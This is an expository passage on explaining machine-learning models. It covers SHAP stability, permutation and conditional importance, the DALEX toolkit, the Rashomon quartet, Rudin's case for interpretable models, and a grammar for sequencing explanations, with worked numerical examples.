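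This experiment is weaker evidence against SHAP than it appears, because the rule predicted an increase whenever the share was above some threshold, regardless of whether the feature's value was above or below average. That rule would fail even for the linear model of mathematics grades from the first section. A student 3 points below average in Portuguese has a share of −2.31, but a higher Portuguese grade would still raise the prediction. The theorem avoids this weakness because it covers every possible rule, including those that use the feature's value.

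The theorem leaves open what attributions can reveal about simpler models, such as linear ones, and attributions still divide the gap between prediction and baseline. Bilodeau and colleagues propose querying the model near the instance. For a group of ten features and a model whose output cannot change too fast, they calculate that roughly 20,000 queries are enough to detect a relevant change more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. For a single feature, a ceteris-paribus profile can detect such a change with perhaps a hundred queries.

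### Newer results

According to *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026), SHAP values do carry information about a model if they are stable, that is, if they barely change between similar instances. They are not always stable. In one medical example, the SHAP value for age was positive for some of a patient's 50 nearest neighbours and negative for others, even among people of nearly the same age. Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game*, agree that current SHAP scores can mislead decision-makers, but propose redefining the scores rather than abandoning Shapley values.

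*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no feature ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when features are strongly correlated. If x2 always equals x1, a model that returns x1 and a model that returns x2 make the same predictions on the data. A faithful ranking puts x1 first for one model and x2 first for the other, so retraining can change the ranking. A stable ranking has to be wrong about one of the models or leave the two features unranked.

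## Which features does the model as a whole depend on?

An attribution explains one prediction. To decide which measurements are worth collecting, or whether a model relies on something it shouldn't, we need a score for each feature across the whole data set. The most common score is permutation importance, the rise in a model's average loss when we shuffle one feature's column. A loss measures how wrong a prediction is, for example by the squared difference between prediction and outcome. The calculation has four steps:

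1. Compute the model's average loss on a data set.
2. Shuffle the values of one feature among the instances, leaving the other features and the outcomes in place.
3. Compute the average loss again and subtract the original loss.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with new shuffles and average the results.

The shuffled feature keeps its distribution but no longer carries any information about the outcome.

*All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) divides the loss after shuffling a feature by the original loss, instead of subtracting. A ratio of 2 means that shuffling doubles the loss, and a ratio of 1 means that the model's accuracy does not depend on the feature. The ratio and the difference rank a single model's features in the same order, but they can differ on which of two models depends more on a feature. If shuffling raises one model's loss from 1 to 3 and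 another's from 10 to 15, the first has the larger ratio and the second the larger difference. The ratio is undefined when the original loss is zero.

The shuffle is repeated because the result of a single shuffle is partly random. Two popular packages, iml and scikit-learn, use five shuffles by default, while *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* cites a recommendation of at least 30. Fisher and colleagues remove the randomness by pairing every instance with every other instance's value of the feature. For the 270 heart-disease patients, this takes 72,630 queries per feature, compared with 270 for one shuffle.

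### Retraining the model, or ignoring the outcomes

Leave-one-covariate-out importance, or LOCO, trains a new model without one feature (covariate) and measures how much the loss rises. Fisher and colleagues call this "algorithm reliance" because it compares two models and does not show how much either one relies on the feature. LOCO also requires access to the training algorithm and data, so querying the model is not enough.

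The mean absolute SHAP value averages the size of a feature's Shapley values over many instances, ignoring their signs. It doesn't use the outcomes, so it measures a feature's effect on predictions, not on accuracy. If a model predicts from a single feature that is unrelated to the outcome, that feature's mean absolute SHAP value can be large, but shuffling the feature would not make predictions for new cases less accurate.

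The running example, f(x1, x2) = (x1 + 1)x2 with x2 always equal to x1, shows how far these scores can differ. Suppose the outcomes equal f, so the model has no loss. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) shows that for a perfect model with squared loss, permutation importance is the average squared change in the prediction.

For an instance with both features equal to t, replacing x1 with an independent value s changes the prediction by t(s − t). The square of this change averages 1/9 + 1/5 = 14/45. Replacing x2 instead changes the prediction by (t + 1)(s − t), and the square of this change averages 44/45.

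Conditional permutation gives each instance only values that occur with its other features. Here x2 determines x1, so permuting x1 this way changes nothing. Retraining without x1 doesn't make the predictions worse either, because the new model can learn x2² + x2, and the same is true for x2.

| Measure | x1 | x2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Permutation importance | 14/45 ≈ 0.31 | 44/45 ≈ 0.98 |
| Conditional permutation | 0 | 0 |
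| LOCO | 0 | 0 |
| Mean absolute SHAP, marginal averaging | 0.13 | 0.51 |
| Mean absolute SHAP, conditional averaging | 0.27 | 0.27 |

All of these numbers are correct. The first row measures how badly this formula would do if we shuffled one of its inputs. Both LOCO scores are zero because we don't need one feature if we have the other. We still need at least one of them, because without either feature the best we can do is always predict the baseline of 1/3, which has a loss of 19/45. Importance can also differ between equally good models. For example, x2² + x2 makes the same predictions on these data, but shuffling x1 would not increase its loss.

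### Training data or test data?

A model may rely on a feature that does not help it predict new cases. Suppose the outcomes are coin flips, coded as −1 and 1, and a flexible model memorises them by patient number. On the training data its squared loss is 0, and shuffling the patient numbers raises it to about 2, so the patient number ranks first in importance. On new patients the loss is already about 2 and shuffling does not change it, so the importance is 0.

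Shuffling a feature in the training data shows how much the model used it to fit the outcomes, whereas shuffling it in test data shows how much it helps the model predict new ones. Breiman's original method for forests shuffles the feature among the instances left out of each tree's random resample, which are about a third of the total on average. Other models need a separate test set or cross-validation. Fisher and colleagues prove that the training data can be enough if the class of possible models is simple relative to the sample size, but this result offers little assurance for a model flexible enough to memorise its data.

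### The case against free shuffling

*Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (Hooker, Mentch and Zhou, 2019) advises against permutation importance when features depend on each other. For example, shuffling pregnancy status in data that include gender would test the model on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women.

Hooker and colleagues separate two problems with permutation importance. The first is that shuffling treats each feature as something we could change on its own, which may not suit the application. The second is extrapolation. Even if we do want the permutation importance of the true relationship, a trained model may give the wrong answer, because much of the score comes from predictions where it had no training data. Hooker and colleagues want to learn about that true relationship, which they distinguish from auditing a fixed model.

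Their main simulation has ten features and an outcome that is a weighted sum of them plus a little noise. The first five features have a weight of 1, x6 has no effect, and the other four have weights of 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5. Only x1 and x2 are correlated. With the true formula, permutation importance would be the same for x1 through x5, however strongly x1 and x2 were correlated. But at a correlation of 0.9, permutation importance ranked x1 and x2 too high for forests and neural networks, although not for linear models.

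The first version of *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* explains the error with a simpler case, where the outcome is x1 plus noise and x2 is correlated with x1 but has no effect. Far from the data, the trees in a forest predict from local averages based on either x1 or x2, so shuffling x2 changes the predictions. Neural network predictions are unstable there, and across 100 networks they varied much more than they did near the data.

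The size of the error depends heavily on the model. When Borgonovo and colleagues repeated the ten-feature simulation with 2,000 instances, only the forest gave x1 and x2 inflated scores. On the Boston housing data, their forest was hardly affected, but a linear regression with interactions was badly affected, even though it explained 92% of the variance in test data. Shuffling the share of land zoned for large lots raised the regression's squared error by about 220. The variance of house prices is only 84, so always predicting the average price would have been far more accurate than using the regression on the shuffled data.

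SHAP values for the same regression had the same problem. For one area with a predicted price of $6,000, property tax had a SHAP value of $448,000, and the regression predicted a price of about minus $1 million for one of the queries used to compute it. A forest cannot be this far off because its predictions are averages of training outcomes.

### Restricting the shuffle

One remedy is to shuffle only the part of a feature that the other features cannot predict. Borgonovo and colleagues do this in four steps:

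1. Replace each feature's values with the values of the same rank in a standard normal distribution.
2. Predict the feature from the others, and record the errors.
3. Shuffle the errors among the instances and add them back to the predictions.
4. Convert the results back to the feature's original scale.

Fisher and colleagues had suggested a version without the conversion, but it can produce values outside the feature's range. With the conversion, the new data have the same distribution as the old if the features are jointly normal after step 1. In the Boston regression, this method reduced the score for land zoning from 220 to 0.72. A second method, which replaces the feature with an artificial copy called a knockoff, reduced it only to 54, so the score also depends heavily on the choice of restriction.

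Hooker and colleagues recommend conditioning on the other features, retraining the model, or ideally both. Retraining alone can mislead, because adding a shuffled feature sometimes improves a model's predictions when the signal is weak.

The drawback of these remedies is that correlated features lose importance because they can stand in for each other. In a linear model with standardised features, a feature with coefficient β has a permutation importance of 2β². If it has a correlation of ρ with one other feature, its conditional importance is 2β²(1 − ρ²), which is 19% of the ordinary score when ρ is 0.9. In the ten-feature simulation, Borgonovo and colleagues calculate conditional scores of 0.033 for x1 and x2 but 0.044 for x7, which has half their weight. Debeer and Strobl (2020), in *Conditional permutation importance revisited*, describe the conditional score as a "more partial quantification"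 of importance.

Switching from one score to the other can even reverse a ranking. In *TRIP*, Foote and Krizanc (2025) simulated eight features with equal weights, six of which formed two correlated groups of three. Ordinary permutation in a forest ranked the two independent features last, while conditional permutation ranked them first. Foote and Krizanc treat the conditional ranking as correct, but since all the weights are equal, one could just as well argue that the features should tie.

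Conditional permutation is also slow on large data sets, so Foote and Krizanc offer a test of whether the ordinary scores are reliable enough to use. It measures how far each shuffled instance is from the training instances that share its leaves in the forest, and compares this with the effect of shuffling a random feature. The test works only on tree-based models and loses power when there are many features.

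### Shuffling features together

Another option is to shuffle correlated features as a group, so that each instance receives all their values from the same other instance. In the running example, shuffling x1 and x2 together gives an importance of 38/45, which is less than the 44/45 for shuffling x2 alone because a joint shuffle creates no impossible pairs. Group shuffling also captures the importance that conditional permutation and LOCO miss when applied to one feature at a time.

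According to the first version of *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation*, the most reliable check for this kind of redundancy is to remove or shuffle pairs of features and then retrain the model. This takes a lot of computation when there are many features, because every pair needs a new model.

A bike-rental example from the same paper shows why retraining may be worth the effort. Temperature looked important in a forest's ordinary permutation scores but quite unimportant when the model was retrained after the shuffle. The paper presents this as a warning about permutation importance. However, the data also include a "feels like" temperature, so the low score may only mean that either temperature can replace the other.

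### Importance from accumulated local effects

*Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (Zhu and Apley, December 2025) proposed a score meant to avoid both extrapolation and the loss of importance among correlated features. Its simplest form, the main-effect importance, is the variance of the feature's accumulated-local profile over the data. If the model is additive in a feature, this equals the variance of that feature's term, however strongly the features are correlated.

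In the running example, the main-effect importance is 1/45 for x1 and 16/45 for x2. With squared loss, the permutation importance of an additive term is twice its variance, so the comparable permutation scores are half of those in the table, or 7/45 for x1 and 22/45 for x2.

Local changes in opposite directions cancel in an accumulated-local profile, so Zhu and Apley also define a total-effect importance that includes interactions. They build many curves, each by taking one instance's local change from each interval and joining these changes. The total-effect importance is the variance over all the curves and all values of the feature.

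The result depends on which changes they join from one interval to the next. Joining changes by size, smallest with smallest and so on, exaggerates the noise in a forest's predictions. Their preferred version joins changes from instances with similar values of the other features.

A total effect much larger than the main effect suggests an interaction. In a neural network for bike rentals, the working-day feature had a main effect of 0.09 and a total effect of 0.56 (both as square roots), mostly because it interacts with the hour of the day, as in the earlier bike-rental model. But this comparison misses the interaction in the running example, where every instance with a given x1 has the same x2, so all the curves coincide and the two scores are equal.

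Zhu and Apley trained 100 neural networks, each on a separate sample of 200 instances in which two features were almost identical and about equally important. All the methods were roughly right on average, but permutation and SHAP scores varied much more between networks than the new method's scores did. In the most lopsided case for each method, the two features scored 0.69 and 0.005 with SHAP, 0.20 and 0.93 with permutation, and 0.20 and 0.38 with the new method.

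With 10,000 instances this instability largely disappeared, but the extrapolation errors remained. In a second simulation, x1 and x2 should have been equally important and x3 less so. For a forest, the preferred total-effect scores were 1.69, 1.65 and 1.24. The permutation scores were 2.29, 1.87 and 2.01, which wrongly put x3 ahead of x2. For a neural network trained on the same data, the permutation scores ranked the features correctly.

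The new scores took at most about three seconds per feature, compared with 10 to 60 seconds for permutation and 12 to 40 minutes for SHAP. But the permutation timings are for 50 shuffles, and with the usual five, the difference between permutation and the new scores would be small.

Whether the method gives the right answer depends on what importance should mean. Zhu and Apley start from a list of desirable properties, some of which they admit are debatable. One is that if the model is additive in a feature, the feature's importance should depend only on its own term. Borgonovo and colleagues tried two different scores based on accumulated local effects in the ten-feature simulation, and one of them gave the correlated x1 and x2 the same importance as x3, x4 and x5. They count this against the score because their standard is conditional importance, but the result is correct by Zhu and Apley's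 standard.

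## How does one interface let explainers work on any model and let models be compared?

All the explainers described so far query a model for predictions, and some, such as permutation importance, also use the true outcomes. Software packages return predictions in different formats. One returns a simple list of numbers, another stores the numbers inside a larger object, and a classifier may return a separate probability for each class. In *DALEX v 1.0 and the Explanatory Model Analysis*, Biecek recalls reviewing many explainers for a talk in 2017 and finding that each was useful but worked in its own way. Biecek started the DALEX package in February 2018 so that people could use them all in the same way.

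### From model to plot

An analysis in DALEX has four steps:

1. Put the model in a wrapper, together with its prediction function, a validation data set, the true outcomes for those data and a label.
2. Pass the wrapper to an explainer, which is a separate function for one aspect of the model.
3. Receive the results as a table of numbers.
4. Pass the table to a common plot function. If it receives tables from several models, it draws them all on one chart and uses the labels to tell them apart.

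This sequence is what Biecek meant by a "grammar" in the 2018 article on DALEX. Any explainer works on any wrapped model, and the plot function accepts any result. The IEMA grammar later added rules for the order of explanations. The wrapper also saves programming work. Linking five kinds of model directly to six explainers would take 30 separate connections, but linking each model and explainer to the wrapper takes only 11.

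The prediction function also sets the scale of the explanations. In one of Biecek's examples, a boosted model predicts the logarithm of a footballer's market value. The wrapper's prediction function converts the output back to euros, so the prediction for Cristiano Ronaldo is about €48 million, and every explanation is in euros too. As with log-odds and probabilities earlier, a model that is additive on the log scale is not additive in euros.

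According to the current manual, *moDel Agnostic Language for Exploration and eXplanation* (Biecek, 2026), only the model is compulsory. If the user supplies no data, DALEX tries to extract the training data from the model. This is convenient but risky for permutation importance, because scores on training data can make a feature look important when the model has merely memorised it. DALEX also cannot check whether the user has supplied the right outcomes. One example in the manual wraps a model of how long dragons live, but supplies their years of birth as the outcomes. This does not affect the break-down attributions the example computes, because they don't use the outcomes, but it would make permutation importance from the same wrapper meaningless.

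The common plot function required some changes to familiar charts. Most charts of permutation importance use bars that start at zero and show only how much the loss rises after shuffling a feature. In DALEX, each bar starts at the model's original loss and ends at the loss after shuffling. A reader comparing two models can therefore see which one is more accurate and which features each depends on.

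### What the first version included

The 2018 package covered these explainers:

- the distribution of residuals, which are the differences between true outcomes and predictions
- partial-dependence and accumulated-local profiles for numerical features
- merging path plots for categorical features, which join categories with similar predictions
- permutation importance
- ceteris-paribus profiles and break-down attributions for single predictions.

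Biecek deliberately left out ICE plots because they did not fit the grammar. This is odd, since a ceteris-paribus profile is an ICE curve under another name. The article doesn't explain why they didn't fit. Perhaps it was because an ICE plot has one curve for every instance, so overlaying several models would make the chart unreadable. The same sentence lists work by Apley among the exclusions, even though the package included Apley's accumulated-local profiles. The exclusion of ICE plots did not last, and current versions of the package can draw the individual curves behind their average.

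### One function for each question

Version 1.0, released in 2020, reorganised the package around the questions that people ask about a model. Each question has one function for a single instance and another for the whole data set:

| Question | Single instance | Whole data set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What does the model predict, and how well? | predict | model_performance |
| Which features contribute? | predict_parts | model_parts |
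| How does the prediction change with a feature? | predict_profile | model_profile |
| Where are the errors? | predict_diagnostics | model_diagnostics |

Previously, some functions, such as prediction_breakdown, were named after a method. Now the user calls predict_parts and chooses the method with a setting called "type". The default is break-down, and the user can switch to Shapley values by changing one word.

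For Ronaldo, both methods show that a high score for ball control raises the predicted value and that age lowers it. His ceteris-paribus profile for age shows much lower values for players over 30. The diagnostics then show something the attributions would not have revealed, that residuals are much more spread out for players like Ronaldo than for all players. Biecek therefore recommends being more suspicious of this prediction.

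To join the package, a new explainer must take a wrapper as its input, return a table that includes the model's label, and come with a way to plot the table. DALEX itself contains few of the calculations. Its functions call other packages, such as iBreakDown for attributions and, in the current version, kernelshap for KernelSHAP. To use a new explainer, users need only learn a new value for "type".

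This convenience has a drawback, since methods with the same interface may measure different things. In the running example, changing the profile type from "partial" to "conditional" turns the flat profile for x1 into a parabola.

### The Python version and other toolkits

Hubert Baniecki, Biecek and three colleagues wrote a Python version, dalex, from scratch in 2020. Every explanation is an object with a table called "result" and a method called "plot", so the four steps are the same as in R. The package can also call the shap and lime packages and fit a small decision tree that imitates the whole model.

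Its main addition is a fairness module, which compares a model's errors between groups of people. For example, it can show whether a classifier gives false positives more often to young men than to older women. The module fits easily into the same design because the wrapper already contains the predictions and outcomes, so the user only has to specify the groups. It covers only group fairness, because Baniecki and colleagues considered measures of individual fairness too unsettled to include. Those measures assess whether a model treats similar people similarly.

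The R and Python versions of Biecek's package are both still in use. The Python version reached 1.8.0 in January 2026, and Biecek published version 2.5.4 for R that July. The Python version has about 1.34 million downloads, including some 37,000 in a recent 30-day period, but these counts include automated downloads by software tests.

DALEX has several alternatives. In R, the iml package has similar functions for partial dependence, according to *Partial-dependence Profiles*. In Python, InterpretML and AI Explainability 360 also bring many explainers together, and scikit-learn, mainly a library for training models, includes permutation importance. Biecek and the other developers of dalex argued in 2020 that a package could combine more methods and connect them to more kinds of model than existing packages did. They were assessing their own competitors, and those packages may have changed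 since. In its chapter *Explaining Models and Predictions*, the online textbook *Tidy Modeling with R* recommends DALEX for methods that must work on any model, and the vip package for the often faster methods that use a model's internal structure.

### Two models with the same error

The standard DALEX example shows why it helps to plot two models on one chart. It uses data on 1,000 apartments in Warsaw to predict price per square metre from five features: floor area, number of rooms, district, floor and year of construction. A linear model and a random forest have identical root mean squared errors on the validation data. SmarterPoland.pl's *DALEX Stories* (2018) raises the question of which model to choose.

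The residuals are the first sign that the models differ. The forest is usually closer to the true price, but about 10% of its errors are larger than the linear model's largest error. *Apartment-prices*, a page of study notes on Biecek and Burzykowski's textbook, reports that the linear model's residuals form two groups, around −200 and 400, and suggests that a yes-or-no feature may be missing. As a rough check, if two-thirds of the residuals were −200 and the rest were 400, they would average zero and their root mean square would be 283. *Explaining machine learning models*, a company's blog post, reports the same error for a linear model on these data.

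District and floor area have the highest permutation importance in both models, but shuffling the year of construction clearly increases the forest's error and hardly affects the linear model. The partial-dependence profiles show that the forest has learned the U shape mentioned earlier, with the highest prices for very old and very new buildings, which a straight line cannot represent. This pattern was built into the data to reflect the poor materials used in rapid construction after the Second World War, so the missing yes-or-no feature is probably whether a building dates from that period.

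The forest seems to be the better model so far, but its residuals show that it greatly underestimates the prices of expensive apartments, which could cost a seller a lot of money. A related weakness appears in the profiles for floor area, which are roughly straight lines for both models but flatter for the forest, because forests tend to pull predictions towards the average. Each model therefore misses something that the other captures. SmarterPoland.pl reports that a new linear model combining the strengths of both has a much lower error than either.

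The example is tidier than most real cases because the data are artificial. According to the manual, they imitate Anscombe's quartet, a set of four small data sets that have identical summary statistics but look very different when plotted. The tie also depends on how the forest is trained. In *Explaining machine learning models*, a forest tuned by cross-validation had an error of 174, and boosted trees had an error of 86. With those models, the choice would have been clear, though the profiles would still have shown how to improve the linear model.

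### Making the comparison fair

Comparing variable importance across models can also mislead when variables carry overlapping information. *Explaining Models and Predictions* compares a linear model with interactions to a random forest, using house prices in Ames, Iowa. Neighbourhood is quite important to the linear model but second least important to the forest. Both models also use latitude and longitude, so the forest may be getting much the same information from those.

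The chapter then explains the predicted price of a duplex built in 1949. On a logarithmic scale, the year of construction gets a break-down share of −0.039 in the linear model and −0.076 in the forest. But DALEX chooses the order of the features separately for each model. When the forest's features follow the linear model's order, the forest's share becomes −0.104. This change in order alone widens the gap between the models from 0.037 to 0.065. A fair comparison of break-down shares therefore requires the same feature order as well as a shared chart. Random sampling can also create small differences in permutation importance, which DALEX computes on 1,000 randomly chosen instances by default.

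*Partial-dependence Profiles* describes agreement between two models' profiles as reassuring, particularly if one model is much more flexible than the other, because it is some evidence that the flexible model has not overfitted. If the profiles disagree, the simpler model may need a transformed feature, as with the year of construction.

### Four equally accurate models

Disagreement can persist even when no model is clearly at fault. Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after a Japanese film in which four witnesses give different accounts of the same event. Biecek, Baniecki and colleagues (2023), in *Performance is not enough*, built an example with four models, which they call the Rashomon quartet. The outcome follows the formula

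y = sin((3x1 + x2)/5) + noise.

There is also a third feature, x3, which has no effect. All three features are normally distributed, and each pair has a correlation of 0.9. On separate test data, all four models explain 72.9% of the variance and have a root mean squared error of 0.354. The noise has a standard deviation of 1/3, so no model could be expected to do better than about 0.333. Their partial-dependence profiles are nevertheless quite different:

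| | x1 | x2 | x3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True formula | Rises and levels off | Rises, with a third of the weight | No effect |
| Linear model | Straight line | Less than a third of the slope for x1 | Slight fall, not significant |
| Decision tree | Rises in steps, flat at the ends | Not used | Not used |
| Random forest | Rises | Rises, half as strong as x1 | Rises, half as strong as x1 |
| Neural network | Rises | Rises, as strong as x1 | Changes direction |

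The differences come from how each model learns. The tree has at most three levels of splits and uses them all on x1, the best single feature, so it never uses x2. The forest considers only some of the features at a time, so it often uses x3 in place of x1. Someone who trained only the forest would conclude that x3 matters and could not tell otherwise from the forest's accuracy.

Biecek and colleagues chose the settings and random seeds to make the four scores match, and they acknowledge that correlated features make such examples easier to construct. The noise accounts for almost 90% of each model's squared error, so the models' predictions cannot differ much for typical instances. Some of the disagreement is probably about combinations that rarely occur, such as a high x1 with a low x3. Biecek and colleagues suggest examining these relationships with accumulated-local profiles.

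Two models can fit equally well and still differ even without correlated features. The paper's appendix gives an example with a single feature x, uniform between −1 and 1, and no noise. The outcome has the same sign as x, and its size is |x| to the power 0.366. The best straight line through zero is 1.268x, and the best model with a single step predicts 0.732 when x is positive and −0.732 when it is negative. Both have a mean squared error of 0.041 and explain about 93% of the variance. But the prediction rises steadily with x in the first model and depends only on the sign of x in the second. At x = 0.1, they predict 0.13 and 0.73, while the true value is 0.43.

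### The range of importance over all good models

If many models are equally good, we could report how much a feature matters across all of them instead of choosing one. Fisher and colleagues do this with model class reliance. They start with a class of models, such as all linear models, and a reference model whose accuracy is acceptable. The Rashomon set contains every model in the class whose expected loss is at most ε above that of the reference model. Model class reliance is then the range

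from the lowest to the highest permutation importance of the feature in the Rashomon set,

with importance measured as a ratio of losses, as before.

For example, suppose x1 and x2 are always equal and have variance 1, and the outcome is x1 plus noise with variance 1. All models of the form wx1 + (1 − w)x2, with w between 0 and 1, make the same predictions on the data and have a squared loss of 1. Shuffling x1 raises the loss to 1 + 2w², so the importance of x1 ranges from 1 to 3. An analyst using the model with w = 0 could correctly report that x1 is irrelevant, while another using w = 1 could report that shuffling it triples the loss. If the lowest importance were well above 1, we would know that every good model in the class relies on x1.

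Fisher and colleagues applied this to COMPAS, a commercial system for predicting reoffending whose formula is secret. They studied a flexible class of models that predict COMPAS scores and found that race, sex and unmeasured proxies for them are probably not the dominant factors in the score. This conclusion assumes that at least one good model in the class relies on these features as much as COMPAS does, and nobody outside the company can check that. The range is also hard to compute. Fisher and colleagues have procedures for linear models and some flexible extensions, but left the problem open for neural networks.

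### Should an interpretable model replace the black box?

Cynthia Rudin, who co-wrote the work on model class reliance, thinks that explaining black boxes is often the wrong goal. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she argues that courts and hospitals should use models that people can understand directly.

Rudin considers it a myth that interpretability reduces accuracy for tabular data with meaningful features, although Breiman's school grades for trees and forests suggest a trade-off between the two. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. Understanding the results, correcting the data and training again helped much more, and the most accurate models were simple. A model with three rules, based only on age and past crimes, predicts reoffending as accurately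 as COMPAS, which requires more than 130 pieces of information. If people make mistakes in 1% of these entries, more than half of all COMPAS questionnaires will contain at least one error.

Rudin's other main argument is that explanations of a black box must be wrong somewhere, because an explanation that matched the model perfectly could replace it. A simple imitation that agrees with a model 90% of the time is wrong about the other 10%, and it may use different features even where the two agree. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that the linear model depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin points out that COMPAS might use only age and criminal history, which are correlated with race.

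This argument works best against surrogates such as LIME. A partial-dependence profile averages the model's own predictions rather than imitating the model, and it can be exactly right while leaving out a great deal. Rudin suggests calling many such results "summaries of predictions", which describes the profile well. But a summary would not tell a judge how the model reached a particular decision.

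Rudin accepts that black boxes can be useful for discovering patterns in data, even if they are not the final product. The apartments example follows this route, with a forest revealing the U shape and a linear model making the final predictions. Gosiewska, Lubon and colleagues (2019), in *SAFE ML*, turn this into an automatic procedure:

1. Train a flexible model, such as boosted trees.
2. Compute its partial-dependence profile for each numerical feature, and cut the feature into intervals where the profile changes level.
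3. Merge the categories of each categorical feature that lead to similar predictions.
4. Train a simple model, such as a linear regression, on the resulting yes-or-no features.

On the Warsaw apartment data, boosted trees had about one-seventh of the squared error of an ordinary linear model. The linear model with the new features had one sixty-fifth. It also beat the boosted trees on two of the other four regression data sets, but on the yacht data its error was about two and a half times theirs. These results are somewhat optimistic because Gosiewska and colleagues used the test data to choose how finely to cut the features.

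In a larger trial with less one-sided results, Gosiewska and Biecek (*Lifting Interpretability-Performance Trade-off via Automated Feature Engineering*, 2020) tested the procedure on 30 classification data sets from OpenML. They measured a model's accuracy by AUC, the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, and its interpretability by how few parameters it has. Overall, the simple models were significantly more interpretable than the flexible ones and not significantly less accurate. On electricity data, the procedure raised the AUC of logistic regression from 0.75 to 0.86, compared with 0.92 for tuned boosted trees.

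The procedure did badly on some data sets. On monks-problems-1, a support vector machine had an AUC of 1.00, but the simple model derived from it had only 0.71. The procedure handles one feature at a time, so it probably lost an interaction. On tic-tac-toe data, the AUC fell from 1.00 for tuned boosted trees to 0.74 for the simple model. Interactions cannot be the reason, because ordinary logistic regression on the original features also had an AUC of 1.00. Merging categories probably removed information that the simple model needed, and in this case the analyst would have done better to follow Rudin's advice and start with the interpretable model.

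## What are the rules of the grammar of model exploration, and what do they add?

Two explainers can give different pictures of the same model, just as the four models in the Rashomon quartet give different pictures of the same data. In the running example, the partial-dependence profile for x1 is flat, while almost all the ceteris-paribus profiles slope. Baniecki, Parzych and Biecek (2020), in *The Grammar of Interactive Explanatory Model Analysis*, argue that the question of which explainer is best is therefore ill-posed. Each explainer shows one aspect of a model, and people who see only that aspect tend to draw wrong or simplistic conclusions. Baniecki and colleagues propose using explainers in sequence, a process they call interactive explanatory model analysis (IEMA), because each answer tends to raise a new question.

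The argument is only partly convincing. For a specific question, one method may well be better than another. For example, accumulated-local profiles are usually safer than partial dependence for a forest trained on strongly correlated features. But profiles don't show which features contributed most to a prediction, and attributions don't show what would happen if a feature changed, so most analyses need more than one explainer.

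In the 2018 article on DALEX, "grammar" meant that any explainer works on any wrapped model. IEMA has a formal grammar, a set of rules that determines which sequences of explanations are valid.

### Sorting the explainers

The rules are based on a table that sorts explainers by what they explain and how. An analyst can explain an instance, a model or the data. Looking at parts means asking how much each feature matters, looking at a profile means asking how the outcome or prediction changes with a feature, and looking at a distribution means asking how common each value is. The grammar contains 17 methods:

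| | Parts | Profile | Distribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instance | SHAP, break-down or LIME attribution | Ceteris-paribus profile | |
| Model | Permutation importance, LOCO, SHAP importance | Partial-dependence profile, accumulated-local profile, SHAP dependence | |
| Data | Pairwise correlations, graphical network | Scatter plot, mosaic plot | Histogram, box plot, bar plot |

Earlier sections covered most of the methods in the top two rows. SHAP importance is the mean absolute SHAP value, and a SHAP dependence plot shows each instance's SHAP value for a feature against the feature's value. The methods in the bottom row are ordinary charts that involve no model. They belong in the table because an explanation can depend heavily on the data. A histogram, for example, can show that a profile extends into a range with hardly any instances.

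### How a formal grammar works

A context-free grammar is a finite set of rules that generates all the valid sequences of a language. It has four components:

- terminals, which are the symbols that appear in a finished sequence
- nonterminals, which are placeholders that still need replacing
- production rules, each of which gives one possible replacement for a placeholder
- a start symbol, which is the placeholder that every derivation begins with.

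"Context-free" means that a rule applies to its placeholder regardless of the symbols around it. *Incremental Context-free Grammar Inference in Black Box Settings* (2024) gives an example with the terminals a and b, the placeholders S and A, and three rules: S becomes aA, A becomes Sb, and A becomes ab. Starting from S, we get aA, and replacing A with ab gives the finished sequence aab. If we replace A with Sb instead, we get aSb, which can lead to aaabb. Almost all programming languages have a context-free grammar, which lets software check whether a program is well formed.

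In the IEMA grammar, the terminals are the 17 methods and the action of choosing a feature. Here are the rules, with placeholders for the rest of the analysis in italics and a plus sign for "followed by":

| Placeholder | Possible replacement |
| --- | --- |
| *explanation* (start symbol) | *instance explanation*, *model explanation* or *data explanation* |
| *instance explanation* | instance parts + *after instance parts* |
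| *after instance parts* | choice of a feature + instance profile + *after instance profile* + *after instance parts* |
| *after instance parts* | model parts + *after model parts* + *after instance parts* |
| *after instance profile* | data distribution + *after instance profile* |
| *after instance profile* | model profile + *after model profile* + *after instance profile* |
| *model explanation* | model parts + *after model parts* |
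| *after model parts* | choice of a feature + model profile + *after model profile* + *after model parts* |
| *after model parts* | data parts + *after data parts* + *after model parts* |
| *after model profile* | data profile + *after data profile* + *after model profile* |
| *after model profile* | data distribution + *after model profile* |
| *data explanation* | data parts + *after data parts* |
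| *after data parts* | data profile + *after data profile* |
| *after data profile* | data profile + *after data parts* |
| *after data profile* | data distribution |

We can also delete *data explanation* or any placeholder that begins with "after", which ends that line of questioning. Names without italics, such as "instance parts", refer to cells in the table of methods, and we finish by replacing each name with a method from its cell.

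### Explaining a footballer's value

Baniecki and colleagues demonstrate the grammar with a boosted model that predicts the market value of footballers from the FIFA 20 video game. This model estimates that Cristiano Ronaldo is worth €38 million, compared with about €48 million for the model in the last section. Their analysis has six steps:

| Question | Explainer | What the rules allow |
| --- | --- | --- |
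| Which features influence Ronaldo's predicted value most? | SHAP attribution | An instance explanation begins with instance parts |
| What would the prediction be if he were younger or older? | Ceteris-paribus profile for age | Choosing a feature and drawing an instance profile can follow instance parts |
| How many players are his age? | Histogram of age | A data distribution can follow an instance profile |
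| Is this relationship typical of other players? | Partial-dependence profile for age | A model profile can follow an instance profile |
| How does value vary with age in the original data? | Scatter plot | A data profile can follow a model profile |
| Which features matter most across all players? | Permutation importance | Model parts can follow instance parts |

The attribution shows that Ronaldo's reactions and ball control raise his predicted value the most, and that age is the only feature that lowers it. This suggests a closer look at age. In the ceteris-paribus profile, the prediction at one end of the age range is more than three times the prediction at the other. The histogram shows that the vast majority of players are younger than Ronaldo, so the model may be unreliable for players like him.

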